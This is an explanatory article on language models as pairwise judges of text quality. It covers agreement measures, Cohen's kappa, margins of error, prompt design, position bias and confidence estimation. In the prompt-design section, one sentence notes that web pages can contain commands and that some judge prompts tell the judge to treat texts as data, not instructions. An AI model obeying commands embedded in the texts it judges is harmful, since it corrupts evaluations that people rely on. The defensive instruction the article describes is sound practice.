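# Language models as pairwise judges of text quality: prompts, generated criteria and agreement with human raters

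## What is a pairwise judgment, and how is agreement with people measured?

A pairwise judgment is a decision about which of two texts is better. Teachers, editors and prize juries often make such judgments, and since about 2023 researchers have made many of them with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads both texts in one prompt, often with a standard to apply, and answers A, B or, if the instructions allow it, neither. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. A judge can also give a pointwise score, which is a grade for a single text.

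A judge can compare texts by a criterion, which is one named quality with a description, such as "algorithm efficiency" for computer code. A rubric is a set of criteria that the judge applies together. A direct judge, which papers often call "vanilla" or "monolithic", gets no criteria and is asked only which text is better. Either a person or a model can write the criteria. Those a model writes from the task alone are self-generated criteria. A model can also learn criteria from human preference pairs, which are pairs of texts with a record of which one a person judged better.

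Writing good criteria by hand is slow, but a model may write criteria that people do not care about. The main question about these methods is whether model-written criteria bring the model's judgments closer to human ones, and how much that depends on human examples. Answering it requires measuring how closely the judgments agree, and the common measures are easy to misread.

### Documents and answers

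Judges compare two kinds of pair. One kind is two documents from a collection. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) drew pairs of snippets from a huge body of web text, books and code, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo which snippet had more educational value. A pair might contain a worked explanation of fractions and a page of football gossip. Neither text was written on request, and the two need not share a topic.

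The other kind consists of two answers to the same request. In an example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a user asks two chatbots to explain, with three examples, how bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. One chatbot repeats itself about the money supply. The other explains interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, prefers the second answer.

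A judge comparing two answers to a request can rely largely on the request, since a reply that ignores the question is plainly worse. Two documents have no shared request, so the judge has only the criterion to go on, and sometimes the criterion does not apply. For example, "algorithm efficiency" does not help in choosing between two recipes. A judge may abstain, or refuse to choose, when the criterion does not fit or the texts seem equal. Results for pairs of answers are therefore weak evidence about pairs of documents, and vice versa.

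The uses also differ. Developers use judgments of document pairs to choose training text. Wettig and colleagues collected verdicts on 250,000 pairs for each of four criteria and used them to train a scorer, a small model that gives any single text a number. They then used the scorer to rate 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Random errors in the verdicts largely cancel out over that many pairs, but a consistent preference for the wrong qualities does not.

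Comparisons between pairs of answers can be used to rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons each model wins. They are also used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on preferences between answers, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers receive higher rewards. Wettig and colleagues note that their scorer learns in the same way as a reward model, except that it is not given a user's request.

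### From Thurstone to MT-Bench

Pairwise judgment is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, a mathematical model that turns many choices between two things (which weight feels heavier, which statement is more extreme) into positions on a scale. Education researchers later applied the idea to marking. Examiners, who in today's terms were direct judges, look at two essays at a time and pick the better one, and their combined picks produce a rank order without any marking scheme.

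MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, applied this method to language models on a larger scale. Six models answered 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from writing to mathematics. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, giving about 3,000 votes. The researchers also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons in both sets, about as often as people agreed with one another.

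The result describes GPT-4, which much stronger models have long since replaced. People still cite the 80% figure, but they tend to omit the conditions attached to it.

### What a percentage of agreement leaves out

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same text as the human raters. Zheng and colleagues define it slightly more precisely, as the probability that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Papers often call agreement "accuracy", which implies that one text is the correct choice when it may only be the more popular one.

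When the judge must choose A or B, a coin flip agrees with people 50% of the time on average, so 60% agreement is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. If ties are also allowed and the guesser picks each of the three options equally often, the baseline drops to 33%. The figures from 2023 look rather different under these two ways of counting. The MT-Bench rows below cover the first question of each conversation, with the number of votes in brackets.

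| Who agrees with whom | Ties included | Only votes where both picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 and people, MT-Bench | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| People and other people, MT-Bench | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| GPT-4 and people, Chatbot Arena | 64% (3,066) | 87% (1,944) |
| GPT-3.5 and people, Chatbot Arena | 54% (3,061) | 83% (1,567) |
| Claude and people, Chatbot Arena | 53% (3,062) | 84% (1,475) |

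The widely quoted figure is in the right-hand column, which excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues dropped more than a third of the votes to calculate it, including those where GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. They counted these reversals as ties because they are a symptom of position bias, the tendency to favour a text because it comes first or second. On Chatbot Arena, dropping ties narrows the differences in agreement among GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude to four points or less. But Claude's 84% agreement is based on fewer than half of the votes. Multiplying each judge's agreement rate by the share of votes kept shows that GPT-4 gave a clear verdict matching the human one on about 55% of all votes, and Claude on about 40%.

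Abstention works the same way. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, declines 30, and matches the human choice on 63 of the remaining 70. Its agreement is 90%. If it had to choose on the other 30 and could only guess, its agreement would fall to about 78%. Someone selecting training text can skip pairs and will care about the 90%, while someone who needs a verdict on every pair will care about the 78%. Readers need to know the share of pairs judged as well as the agreement. If two judges abstain on different pairs, their agreement figures are not directly comparable.

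Researchers also drop pairs on which the human raters disagreed. This is defensible, since a split panel gives no verdict to match, but it removes the hardest cases. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, validated its judge on labels for single texts rather than pairs. On items where two human annotators agreed, the judge matched them in 84% to 96% of cases for most labels. On one label with four options, it matched them only 44.9% of the time, which rose to 85.2% once the researchers merged the four options into two. So a judge can still differ from people on items where they agree with each other, and the number of options matters at least as much as human consensus.

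The choice of pairs can determine the agreement rate, even if no pairs are filtered out afterward. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models widened. Wettig and colleagues tested their document prompts on deliberately clear-cut cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with the researchers' own preferences on over 97% of pairs for three criteria and on 92% for the fourth, the amount of facts and trivia. This is a sensible check that the prompts work, but it doesn't estimate agreement on pairs of ordinary web pages.

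### People as the benchmark

If people agree with each other on 81% of pairs, a judge should not have to agree with them on every pair, but it can agree with them on more than 81%. Assume that each pair has one right verdict and that every rater finds it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.81 gives a q of about 0.89. A judge that was always right would then agree with any single rater on about 89% of pairs, which is the highest rate possible under these assumptions.

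GPT-4's 85% lies between the two figures. To beat the human benchmark, it only had to make slightly fewer mistakes than the average rater. The calculation is a rough guide, because real pairs differ in difficulty and some disagreements are matters of taste. Under the same assumptions, the majority vote of three raters is right about 97% of the time, which raises the ceiling to the same figure. Agreement with a majority is therefore not comparable to agreement between two individuals, though papers sometimes print them side by side.

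Human verdicts can also be less settled than they look in a dataset. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The raters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

Measuring how often model judges agree with each other is no substitute for measuring how often they agree with people. In the Chatbot Arena data, with ties dropped, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other 96% of the time but with people only 83% and 84% of the time. Some of that gap may arise because pairs on which both judges pick a winner are easier. Shared bias would also produce a gap, and DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* that it can lead judges to agree with each other and still be wrong.

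### Correcting for chance: Cohen's kappa

A 50% baseline assumes that both verdicts are equally common. Often they aren't. Say a developer compares a new system with an old one on 100 requests. People prefer the new system's text in 80 pairs, the judge prefers it in 90, and the two agree on 80. Those totals leave only one way to fill in the table:

| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old | Total |
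|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer new | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| People prefer old | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Eighty per cent sounds respectable. Yet a judge that chose the new system every time, without reading a word, would also agree on 80 pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters with these habits would reach by luck and asks how much of the remaining distance the judge covers:

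kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would prefer the new system in 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of pairs and the old one in 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so chance agreement is 0.74. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The bottom row shows that the judge did poorly when people preferred the old system, agreeing with them in only five of 20 pairs.

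In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge checked single chatbot responses for violations of a rubric. It agreed with six human annotators on 86.7% of 180 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71, and the kappa between the humans was within 0.05 of that. Raw agreement was less than seven percentage points higher than in the invented example, but kappa was three times as high because the two labels were more evenly balanced.

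In pairwise work, kappa also depends on how the verdicts are labelled. Suppose the new system's text had appeared as A in a random half of the same 100 pairs and as B in the other half. If each verdict is recorded as "A" or "B" instead of "new" or "old", both labels become about equally common, chance agreement falls to 0.5, and kappa rises from 0.23 to about 0.60, even though the judge hasn't changed. The 0.23 measures whether the judge can tell when the old system did better, and the 0.60 measures whether it picks the right text from a shuffled pair. Two documents from a collection usually have no "new" and "old", so only the A-or-B version is possible. Readers can't interpret a paper's kappa properly unless it says which labels were used.

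### How much 70 pairs can show

Human verdicts are expensive, and many test sets are small. With n independent pairs and an agreement of p, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70 pairs, the margin is 9.4 percentage points at 80% agreement, 8.4 at 85% and 10.1 at 75%. A reported 80% therefore has a 95% interval of about 71% to 89%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and reducing it to three points at 80% agreement takes nearly 700 pairs.

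Kappa has an even wider margin of error. With balanced labels and 80% agreement, 70 pairs give a kappa of 0.60 with a margin of about 0.19. In the lopsided example above, the margin is about as large as the kappa of 0.23, even with 100 pairs.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs helps somewhat, because only the pairs where exactly one judge matches people affect the difference between their scores. If one judge matches people on 56 of 70 pairs and another on 52, the difference is nearly six percentage points, but it may come from just ten pairs, with the first judge matching people on seven and the second on three. Ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Detecting small gains from adding or refining criteria therefore takes more than 70 pairs.

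The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Wettig and colleagues formed 1,600 pairs for each criterion by matching every document in one set of 40 with every document in another. One unusual document therefore affects 40 verdicts, so the 1,600 pairs provide much less information than 1,600 independent pairs would.

### Judges against several raters

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have looked for better measures than percentage agreement. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that no agreed threshold defines good enough agreement, and that majority labels hide what individual raters thought. Their test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge matches the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater did. The test allows the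 judge to do slightly worse than the omitted rater because it is cheaper. If the judge passes this comparison for at least half of the raters, the researcher may use it in place of human raters.

That procedure requires the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens when many people each contribute a few votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item and measures how well they agree, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and measures again. It repeats this over many random resamples. The judge passes if agreement does not fall by more than a tenth of the existing human disagreement. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

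Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but works with any number of raters. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, people reach an alpha of 0.28. If the two verdicts were equally common, that would mean agreeing on about 64% of pairs, far below the 81% on MT-Bench. Replacing one of the three human raters with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B instead lowered it to 0.12. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, model judges passed this replacement test in 35% of the combinations tried, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt.

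Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so they advise against running the test when alpha is below 0.2. Several of their preference datasets fall below 0.2, though these contain generated images, video and speech, not text.

The form of the question may also lower agreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider raters who find more than one verdict reasonable, such as "A wins" and "tie", but may choose only one. Two people with identical views can then give different answers, and a judge can look wrong for choosing a different reasonable verdict. They suggest letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable, or offering an explicit option for doubt. In their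 simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the selection of a judge more than the choice of agreement measure did.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls for validation against human judgments on a representative sample, which rules out testing only on easy pairs. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, chosen at random and kept apart from the data used to tune the judge. Arawjo also advises aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61 and considers a judge below 0.41 not worth the trouble. The 30-label minimum is for correcting a judge's errors; an agreement rate measured on so few labels would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

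The correction is necessary even for good judges. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, because its errors were biased in one direction. For example, if a judge tends to pick longer texts and the new system writes longer ones, the judge's errors will mostly favor the new system, and a larger sample will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

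For two-way verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating the judge's two error rates on items with human labels, then adjusting its totals. In the example of the two systems, the judge matched 75 of the 80 human preferences for the new text (0.9375) and 5 of the 20 for the old (0.25). The corrected win rate is (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.9375 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.80, which equals the human figure, compared with 0.90 before correction. But because the divisor is only 0.1875, any error in the judge's win rate grows more than fivefold in the corrected one. The correction does not make a weak judge any better, and only more human verdicts help. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes planning for this from the start, with the judge rating everything, people rating a subsample, and more of the human ratings going to the kinds of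 item on which the judge predicts people badly.

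## How is the comparison prompt built?

A prompt for pairwise judgment has up to five parts: a question, a criterion with its description, the two texts, space for reasoning, and the permitted answers. Researchers design each part differently, and their choices affect both the verdicts and how to interpret any agreement with human raters. For example, Wettig and colleagues wrote their prompt for comparing documents from the general web, while Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CritiQ*, wrote separate document-comparison prompts for Python code, mathematics and logic.

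| Part | Wettig and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which excerpt fits the criterion better? | Code: which file will human annotators rate higher? Math: which text is of higher mathematical quality? Logic: which text is more logical? |
| Criterion | One of four, in a sentence or two | One of about 20 per subject, sometimes several paragraphs long |
| Texts | Excerpts under the labels "Option A" and "Option B" | Texts under the labels A and B |
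| Reasoning | None | An analysis of A, an analysis of B, then a comparison |
| Answers | A or B | A, B or None |

Both teams give the judge one criterion per call. Wettig and colleagues also tried all four criteria at once and got worse verdicts.

The labels keep the judge from mixing up the two documents or confusing them with the instructions. Web pages can contain commands, so some researchers add a warning. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of seventeen judges, several prompts tell the judge to treat the text as data, not instructions.

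### Four questions for web text

Wettig and colleagues wanted criteria that apply to many kinds of text, require some understanding of the content, rarely produce ties and don't duplicate one another. They chose writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and required expertise. The verdicts on these four criteria overlap only partly. Most correlations between them are 0.45 to 0.55, and the correlation between writing style and required expertise is 0.29.

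The researchers tried several wordings of the prompt. For the first criterion, the judge picks the text with the "more polished and beautiful writing style". They used "style" to focus the judge on the writing rather than the subject. In their trials, "polished" led the judge to favour academic prose and "beautiful" led it to favour literary prose, so they kept both. Adding "trivia" to the question about facts helped the judge choose texts on niche topics and fictional worlds, and a further instruction tells the judge to prefer obscure facts to common knowledge.

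The educational value question gives clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, and questions and answers as examples. Wettig and colleagues picked features they thought would help a language model learn to reason, so the criterion is narrower than its name suggests. Required expertise differs from educational value because text that requires more of it isn't necessarily better. A patent, for example, requires more expertise than a nursery rhyme. The researchers wanted to know how the difficulty of training text affects the model trained on it.

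They chose the final wording by looking at a few examples, but recommend that others build a proper test set first. They found that a plain opening line ("You are a helpful assistant") worked better than describing the judge as an expert in every subject. They also told the judge to ignore the texts' language, length and order, but GPT-3.5-turbo still showed position bias.

Newer judges seem less sensitive to wording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased their instructions on 48 items, no judge changed more than four verdicts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed none. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning, and a better model should still respond when a new word changes the criterion, as when "polished" replaces "beautiful".

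### Why easy pairs flatter a judge

GPT-3.5-turbo often agreed with Wettig and colleagues on clear-cut pairs, which they drew from 40 documents they considered strong on each criterion and 40 they considered weak. For educational value, the strong set was Khan Academy lessons, textbooks and broad Wikipedia articles, while the weak set included reality TV transcripts, fantasy novels and gossip. A judge could get nearly all of these pairs right by recognising the genre, without assessing how well anything was explained. For writing style, the strong set included Shakespeare and the weak set included spam. The lower agreement on facts and trivia (92%, against over 97% on the other criteria) may reflect a harder test, since its weak set contained textbook explanations and Wikipedia plot summaries, which also contain many facts.

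Wettig and colleagues write in one place that they did not use the test documents to refine the prompts, and in another that they used them for prompt tuning, so it is unclear how independent the test was.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) took 200 excerpts from school texts that teachers had compared for readability and showed pairs of them to six small judges in both orders. On the quarter of pairs that the teachers' ratings placed furthest apart, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders 96% of the time, compared with 66% on the closest quarter. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 96% and 57%.

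Brocai and Becker's own conclusion is more favorable to testing judges on easy pairs. The ranking of a whole collection suffers little when a judge is inconsistent on two similar texts, but a lot when it puts a bad text above a good one. They also tested the six judges on student essays, which made twelve combinations of judge and dataset. Across these, consistency on far-apart pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the judge's ranking matched the human one, compared with 0.25 for close pairs. So a judge that failed the test of Wettig and colleagues would be useless for ranking, but one that passes may still be poor at ordering the ordinary pages in the middle, which make up most of the web.

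### Judging quality or predicting the raters

Guo and colleagues ask in their code prompt which file "human annotators will consider to be of higher quality". In their math and logic prompts, they ask which text is better and don't mention annotators. These are different tasks, because a judge that finds a subtle bug should mark the file down when assessing quality, but when predicting the annotators' opinion it should first consider whether they would have noticed the bug.

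To predict the annotators' choices, the judge also needs some idea of who they are. For each subject, three of the paper's authors compared the texts, following written guidelines. The code guidelines favour files that teach beginners, solve an algorithm problem or make sense on their own. They count against configuration files, very simple code and files that only start up a larger project. A well-written configuration file would therefore lose to a decent tutorial. The worker prompt, which is the one the judge sees, doesn't include the guidelines, so the judge has to infer these preferences from the criterion or from what it has learned about annotators in general.

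The better question depends on the purpose. Asking about the annotators makes sense if the aim is to reproduce their preferences cheaply over a large collection, although the judge is then supposed to reproduce their mistakes too. Asking about quality makes sense if the judge might be more accurate than the raters, but then some of its disagreements with them will be correct and still count against it. Guo and colleagues' results can't show which wording produces more agreement, because the subject changes along with the wording.

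In their readability test, Brocai and Becker gave the judge the same question that the teachers had answered, about which text is easier for students to understand, and told it that it was a school teacher. Reusing the raters' original instructions seems like the obvious default when they are available, and it makes disagreements between the judge and the raters much easier to interpret.

### Reasoning and abstention

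Guo and colleagues require a reply in JSON, a format with named fields that a program can read. The judge fills in an analysis of A, an analysis of B, a comparison, and finally the answer. The order matters because a language model writes from start to finish, so reasoning placed after the answer can justify it but not influence it.

How much the reasoning helps probably depends on the subject. Li and colleagues compared JEV, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, with GPT-6 Astra, which also gave no explanation in its reply but could reason before replying. On pairs of answers and some single-answer checks, JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when the verdict was apparent from the text, as with chat quality. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on math and 28 on logic puzzles, where the judge has to work something out. The two models differ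 in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Separate analysis fields may matter less for models that can reason before replying than they did for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the open model that Guo and colleagues used as a judge.

Even when a prompt sets a fixed reply format, some replies don't follow it. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) compared four small judges on 620 pairs of answers but could use only 534, because they needed valid replies from every judge with the answers in both orders. Dropping the other 14% may have removed unusual texts.

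Guo and colleagues let the judge answer None in the last field when the criterion doesn't apply, the texts are equally good, or the judge is unsure. Because None covers all three cases, readers can't tell from the results whether a criterion rarely applies or the judge finds it difficult.

Guo and colleagues leave out the pairs on which the judge answered None when they calculate a criterion's accuracy. This is reasonable for a criterion such as "algorithm efficiency", which should not be penalised for being irrelevant to a pair of configuration files. The other criteria can still decide such a pair, since the final verdict is a majority vote. But the share of pairs judged also matters, because a criterion's accuracy may be based on very few of them. Guo and colleagues kept a few code criteria on which the judge abstained more than 60% of the time, because they were accurate on the rest.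 There were 25 human preference pairs for code, so the accuracy of each of these criteria is based on fewer than ten.

Wettig and colleagues instead told the judge to choose even if the texts seemed similar, so they needed another way to detect uncertain judgments.

### From a letter to a probability

The model judged each pair of texts 20 times on each criterion, with the texts shown in both orders. The judge's confidence in a text is the share of these verdicts it wins, so 16 wins out of 20 gives a confidence of 0.80. This works only if the model's answers vary a little at random, as they do under most default settings. The whole set of verdicts cost $2,820, or about 0.3 cents per pair and criterion.

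A single call is enough to measure a language model's confidence in its choice if its token probabilities are available. Before the model writes a word, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If it gives 0.60 to "A" and 0.15 to "B", with the rest spread over other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Wettig and colleagues could not use this method because they did not have access to these probabilities for GPT-3.5-turbo.

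*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to educational web pages and read the probabilities directly from GPT-4.1 mini. On 500 samples, the results differed from those of repeated sampling by less than 0.03 on average, with 20 times fewer calls. This difference is surprisingly small. If each repeated estimate used 20 calls, as the saving suggests, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.09 whenever the judge was evenly split. The judge was therefore probably close to certain about most pairs. The check supports reading the probabilities directly, but it is weaker evidence for close pairs, where the exact probability matters most.

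The shortcut of using the answer's probability also suits one-word answers better than written reasoning. *CritiQ*-style replies contain an analysis before the answer, and that analysis usually determines the answer. The probability of the final letter then reflects confidence based on that one analysis, although a second analysis might have favored the other text. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a compromise in one version of its prompt, which tells the judge to check facts and instructions internally but still reply with a single letter, whose probability the researchers record.

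Many companies don't reveal token probabilities, including most of the nine providers that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges. Researchers can instead ask the judge to state a probability in its reply, as Li and colleagues did, but the quality of these statements varies a lot. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is correct, GPT-6 Astra was less confident in a randomly chosen wrong verdict than in a randomly chosen right one about 91% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

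### Asking in both orders

Position bias affects all of these probabilities. Suppose a judge chooses text A with probability 0.80 when A comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. Neither figure is reliable alone. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and average the results, which gives (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65, a mild preference for A. If a judge always picks the first text, its probabilities for A are 1 and 0, and the average is correctly 0.50, since its choices give no information about which text is better.

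Plain averaging assumes that position moves the probability by the same amount in each direction, which can't be true near the extremes because 0.99 has almost no room to rise. The plain average of 0.99 and 0.50 is about 0.75, but averaging the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converting back gives 0.91. For the earlier example, the two methods give similar results (0.65 and 0.67). Both original probabilities are still worth keeping, because an average of 0.65 could also come from 1.00 and 0.30, where swapping the order of the texts reverses the verdict.

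If the judge gives only a letter and its verdict flips when the order is swapped, the pair is usually scored as a tie. The second call then mainly flags doubtful verdicts. Shaik and colleagues found that when the verdict flipped, their four judges' first calls were right only 47% to 51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When order made no difference, the judges picked the correct answer in 60% to 69% of pairs, so roughly a third of the stable verdicts were still wrong.

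Repeating the prompt with the texts in the same order does not help with position bias. With randomness switched off, the four judges tested by Shaik and colleagues changed none of their 100 verdicts when the prompt was repeated, but each changed between 19 and 47 when the texts were swapped. Similarly, Qwen 3 8B gave some of the most repeatable verdicts of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, but had the strongest position bias.

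Researchers also cannot apply the same correction to every judge, because order affects judges differently. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent results. It chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such results, with 68 favouring the second text and 38 the first.

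Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. To avoid some of the second calls, Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity during the first call whether swapping the order would flip the verdict. It did better than chance for all four judges, and better than the judge's stated confidence and other outward signs. They haven't measured how many calls this would save, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

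### Order effects in recent models

In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported how often judges reversed their verdict when two answers swapped places. RewardBench contains chat, safety and reasoning questions, and JudgeBench is harder.

| Judge | Reversals, RewardBench (1,500 pairs) | Reversals, JudgeBench (350 pairs) | JudgeBench: always first / always second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1 / 2 |
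| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 6 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | 8.7% | 14 / 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 12.9% | 8 / 37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.1% | 24.9% | 36 / 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% | 83 / 16 |

Answer order has almost no effect on the best judge in the table. It still seriously affects cheap judges on hard pairs, and those are the judges people use for hundreds of thousands of comparisons. The last column also shows why the share of verdicts for the first answer, a common summary figure, is misleading. On JudgeBench, GPT-OSS 120B chose the first answer 48% of the time even though it reversed a quarter of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, because the reversals in each direction cancelled out.

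Averaging the two orders changed accuracy by less than one point for each judge in the table. For GPT-4.1 mini, it made confidence better at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones. The chance that a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one rose from 63% to 78% over the two benchmarks combined.

Reversal rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. Li and colleagues and Norman and colleagues both used 350 JudgeBench pairs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed 12.9% of its verdicts in the first study and only 2.0% in the second. One difference is that Norman and colleagues collected written reasoning with each verdict, while Li and colleagues asked only for the verdict and probabilities. GPT-5.4 had the lower rate in the study by Li and colleagues, at 5.2%, compared with 10.5% in the study by Norman and colleagues, where its built-in reasoning was off. A published reversal rate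 is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate with a new prompt.

Judges seem to be less consistent on subjective criteria. In *FiRE* (2026), judges compared translations from English into Chinese on faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style, one at a time, and over 30% of verdicts changed with the order. Allowing ties does not solve the problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which is about advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges could choose A, B or a tie. They were inconsistent on 31% of comparisons on average, and the lowest rate was 24%. A third option creates more ways to be inconsistent, such as moving from A to a tie, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

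All of these recent figures come from pairs of answers. The readability test by Brocai and Becker used documents, but only small models as judges. Anyone comparing web pages with a current model should run a sample of their own pairs in both orders before relying on a single call per pair.

### Cutting texts and matching their length

Wettig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo often chose between long documents based on their order, so they compared random excerpts of 256 to 512 tokens and told the judge that the texts were incomplete. Garrod and colleagues also limit texts to 512 tokens (roughly 380 English words), to suit the small scorer they train on the verdicts.

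The order of the texts can still affect a weaker judge's choice when the texts are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs in one set of long outputs. A judge guessing at random would do this half the time.

In a short excerpt, a proof may lose its conclusion and a function may lose the definitions it depends on, so the judgment depends partly on where the document was cut. This matters more for code and math than for writing style, which a reader can usually recognise within a few paragraphs.

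A large difference in length between the two texts can also bias the verdict. Wettig and colleagues gave both excerpts in a pair the same number of tokens. Guo and colleagues kept their texts whole and paired ones of similar length when they collected verdicts to train their scorer. Matching lengths is more reliable than telling the judge to ignore length, but the judge then rarely compares a short, elegant program with a long one.

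Matching texts by length may be less necessary now. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011) for any of their 21 judges, though they tested only one prompt, on MT-Bench answers. A related bias towards elaborate writing persists in some judges. In tests by Li and colleagues, JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6% when the worse of two answers was written more elaborately, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Matching by length would not remove this bias, because two texts with the same number of tokens can still differ in how elaborately they are written.

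## Is comparing two texts more reliable than scoring each one?

A judge can choose between two texts by giving each a pointwise score in a separate call and picking the one with the higher score. This rules out position bias because each text appears alone, but a 7 for one essay and an 8 for another are comparable only if the judge applied the same standard both times. Comparing the texts directly doesn't require a shared scale, and small differences are easier to notice with both texts in view.

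Judges tend to distinguish similar texts better when they compare them than when they score each one. But comparison can also give too much weight to a confident or elaborate style, and the verdicts don't always form a consistent ranking.

### Ten documents and 45 pairs

Wettig and colleagues tested both scoring and pairwise comparison on ten documents that they had ranked by writing style. A passage by F. Scott Fitzgerald came first, a film review came fifth, and a string of random characters came last. GPT-3.5-turbo scored each document from 1 to 10 and, separately, compared all 45 pairs.

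The researchers measured the match with their own ranking using Kendall's tau, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of items in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings have a tau near 0. The comparisons reached 0.79 and the single scores 0.61. If there are no ties, the comparisons put about 40 of the 45 pairs in the researchers' order and the single scores about 36, a difference of only about four pairs, on one criterion, with a model from 2023.

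Results varied less between runs for comparisons (a standard deviation of 0.01, against 0.06 for scores), but all three runs used the same ten documents, so this may not hold for others. Each document also took part in nine comparisons per run, so random errors could partly cancel out, more than they could with scoring. Averaging nine scores per document would have been a fairer test.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose pointwise scores instead for *DataMan*, a system for selecting training text. They argued that even people struggle to separate the top three of the same ten documents: the Fitzgerald passage, the abstract of a gene-editing paper and a Wikipedia article about a coal shortage. That seems right, but close texts are hard to separate with scores too. Their trained scorer gave six of the ten documents 4 out of 5 for overall quality, including the Fitzgerald passage, a restaurant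 review and a Reddit post. Scores this coarse suit their aim of keeping every acceptable text but are little use for ranking.

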